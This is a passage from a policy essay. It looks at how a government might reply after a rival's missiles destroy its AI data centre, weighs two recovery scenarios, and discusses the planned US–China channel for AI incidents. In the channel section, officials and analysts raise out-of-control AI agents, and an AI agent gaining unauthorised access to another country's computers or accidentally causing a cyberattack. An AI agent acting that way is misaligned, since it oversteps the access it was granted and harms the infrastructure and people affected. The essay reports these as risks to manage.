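| Public claim that work continues undamaged | Moderate | Low, since it may sound like reassurance or defiance | None directly | May reassure investors, but may bring another strike |
| Silence | None | Low, since it may mean acceptance or a secret reply to come | Lowest at first | Lets the project recover or move unobserved |

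The replies that would help the president recover her position in the race are also the most likely to alarm the neighbour. Cutting off his supply of chips would slow his AI programme, which he could see as another attempt to dominate him. If the company releases an impressive model, he learns that his strike achieved little. An open release, which lets anyone download the model, might calm him by narrowing the gap he feared, but it would give away part of her lead.

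Silence can work only if the public doesn't know about the attack. Covert sabotage might look like a technical fault, in which case the public would have no attack to demand retaliation for. MIRI's essay reports that in two tabletop crisis exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and the arrangement was stable. The essay warns that this is a small sample. Players in an exercise also don't have to answer to a public that finds out.

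After a visible strike, the most promising response seems to be an exercise or an announced strike on a prepared target, combined with a letter to the Security Council. The president would publicize these steps but decline to comment on her losses or the state of the project.

### The same strike with two outcomes

Suppose the president's country was a year ahead in AI before the strike. The neighbour's missiles wreck its data centre at night and kill nobody. In the morning, the neighbour's leader announces that he has stopped a project that threatened his own country's survival and wants nothing else.

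In one version, the company had saved a copy of the model at another site, and it rents enough computing power to resume training in six weeks. The president warns the neighbour through a third government, fires a dozen missiles at the empty ridge and declares the exchange over. Her officers can accept a six-week delay, and the neighbour can dismiss a few craters. Judging from Al Udeid, the shooting could end within days.

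The president faces a harder test when training resumes and the neighbour realises that his strike gained him very little time. If he attacks again, she will have to answer to a public that has already seen the ridge hit, and threshold erosion begins. To avoid this, she would probably have to change the project as well as reply to the strike. She might accept a limit on AI systems doing AI research without people, the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. She could present the limit as a safety measure adopted during the repairs. The neighbour would still want a way to check it, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either side could easily verify a promise to slow down.

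In the other version, the company needs a year to replace the lost chips, and the neighbour catches up. The pictures on television are the same, and much of the public may want no more retaliation than in the first version. But the officers and ministers know that a strike on the ridge will not recover the lost year. They may press for an attack on the neighbour's data centres that would set it back a year too, and the neighbour would probably retaliate. Their *D* would then be larger than the neighbour's *T*, and no reply would both satisfy them and go unanswered.

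If repairs take longer than a year, the president falls behind, and Hendrycks and Khoja's argument starts to apply to her. She then has the same reason to sabotage the neighbour that he had to sabotage her. Delaney thinks China would probably trigger escalation if it attacked American AI while racing ahead itself. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI. So a symbolic reply could hold in this version only if the neighbour slowed his own programme, which is a much larger concession than leaving a dozen missiles unanswered.

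The harm from losing a year depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose AI capability could be measured on a single scale and doubled every year. A country a year behind would have half its rival's capability. If automated research made capability double every month, it would have less than one four-thousandth. Hendrycks and Khoja fear something like the faster case, in which a short lead becomes overwhelming. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment brings lasting dominance. RAND similarly argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it manages risks and recovers from disruption somewhat better.

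If Mazarr and RAND are right, the president could accept the loss of a year, as leaders have accepted other expensive losses. Delaney also thinks the United States could meet most of its aims in a world where both powers survive and neither dominates. But the president's decision would depend on what she and her officers believed about AI at the time, and they might believe the more frightening account even if it were wrong.

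Preparation before an attack could help turn the second outcome into the first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem resilient enough to ride out disruption on the way to advanced AI. The main aim is to deter conflict, but resilience would also leave a struck government with less to avenge. However, a project that recovers easily gives a determined saboteur a reason to plan a bigger attack.

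### What the US–China channel could carry

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. The two countries also created a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it. The announcement also did not name the agencies that would run the channel.

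The dialogue had begun by November, but on the 12th EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the two countries were establishing it so that either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

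The governments seem to have had accidents and criminals in mind. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports that, before the summit, Bessent said officials had discussed out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included deliberate attacks that use AI. A missile strike on a data centre fits none of these descriptions, because AI is the target and need not have caused anything.

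The channel could still help prevent such a strike. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. Either government could also use the channel to deny responsibility for an unexplained failure at a data centre. A guilty government could issue the same denial, so it would probably persuade only a government already inclined to believe it.

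The channel looks less suitable for giving notice of a symbolic strike. Triolo expects it to need technical staff, who might work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. They could explain a software failure, but they would have to pass a warning about a military target quickly to the people who command the missiles. Sisson thinks incidents affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders fast, so the two governments could design a route for urgent military messages. Without one, a leader would do better to use a military hotline or a mediator.

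A struck state would also have a reason to keep quiet. If it reported that a training run had failed and asked whether the other government was responsible, it might tell the saboteur how well the attack had worked. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that its survival will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. Each will probably report less than it knows about its most advanced projects, the ones the other side has most reason to fear.
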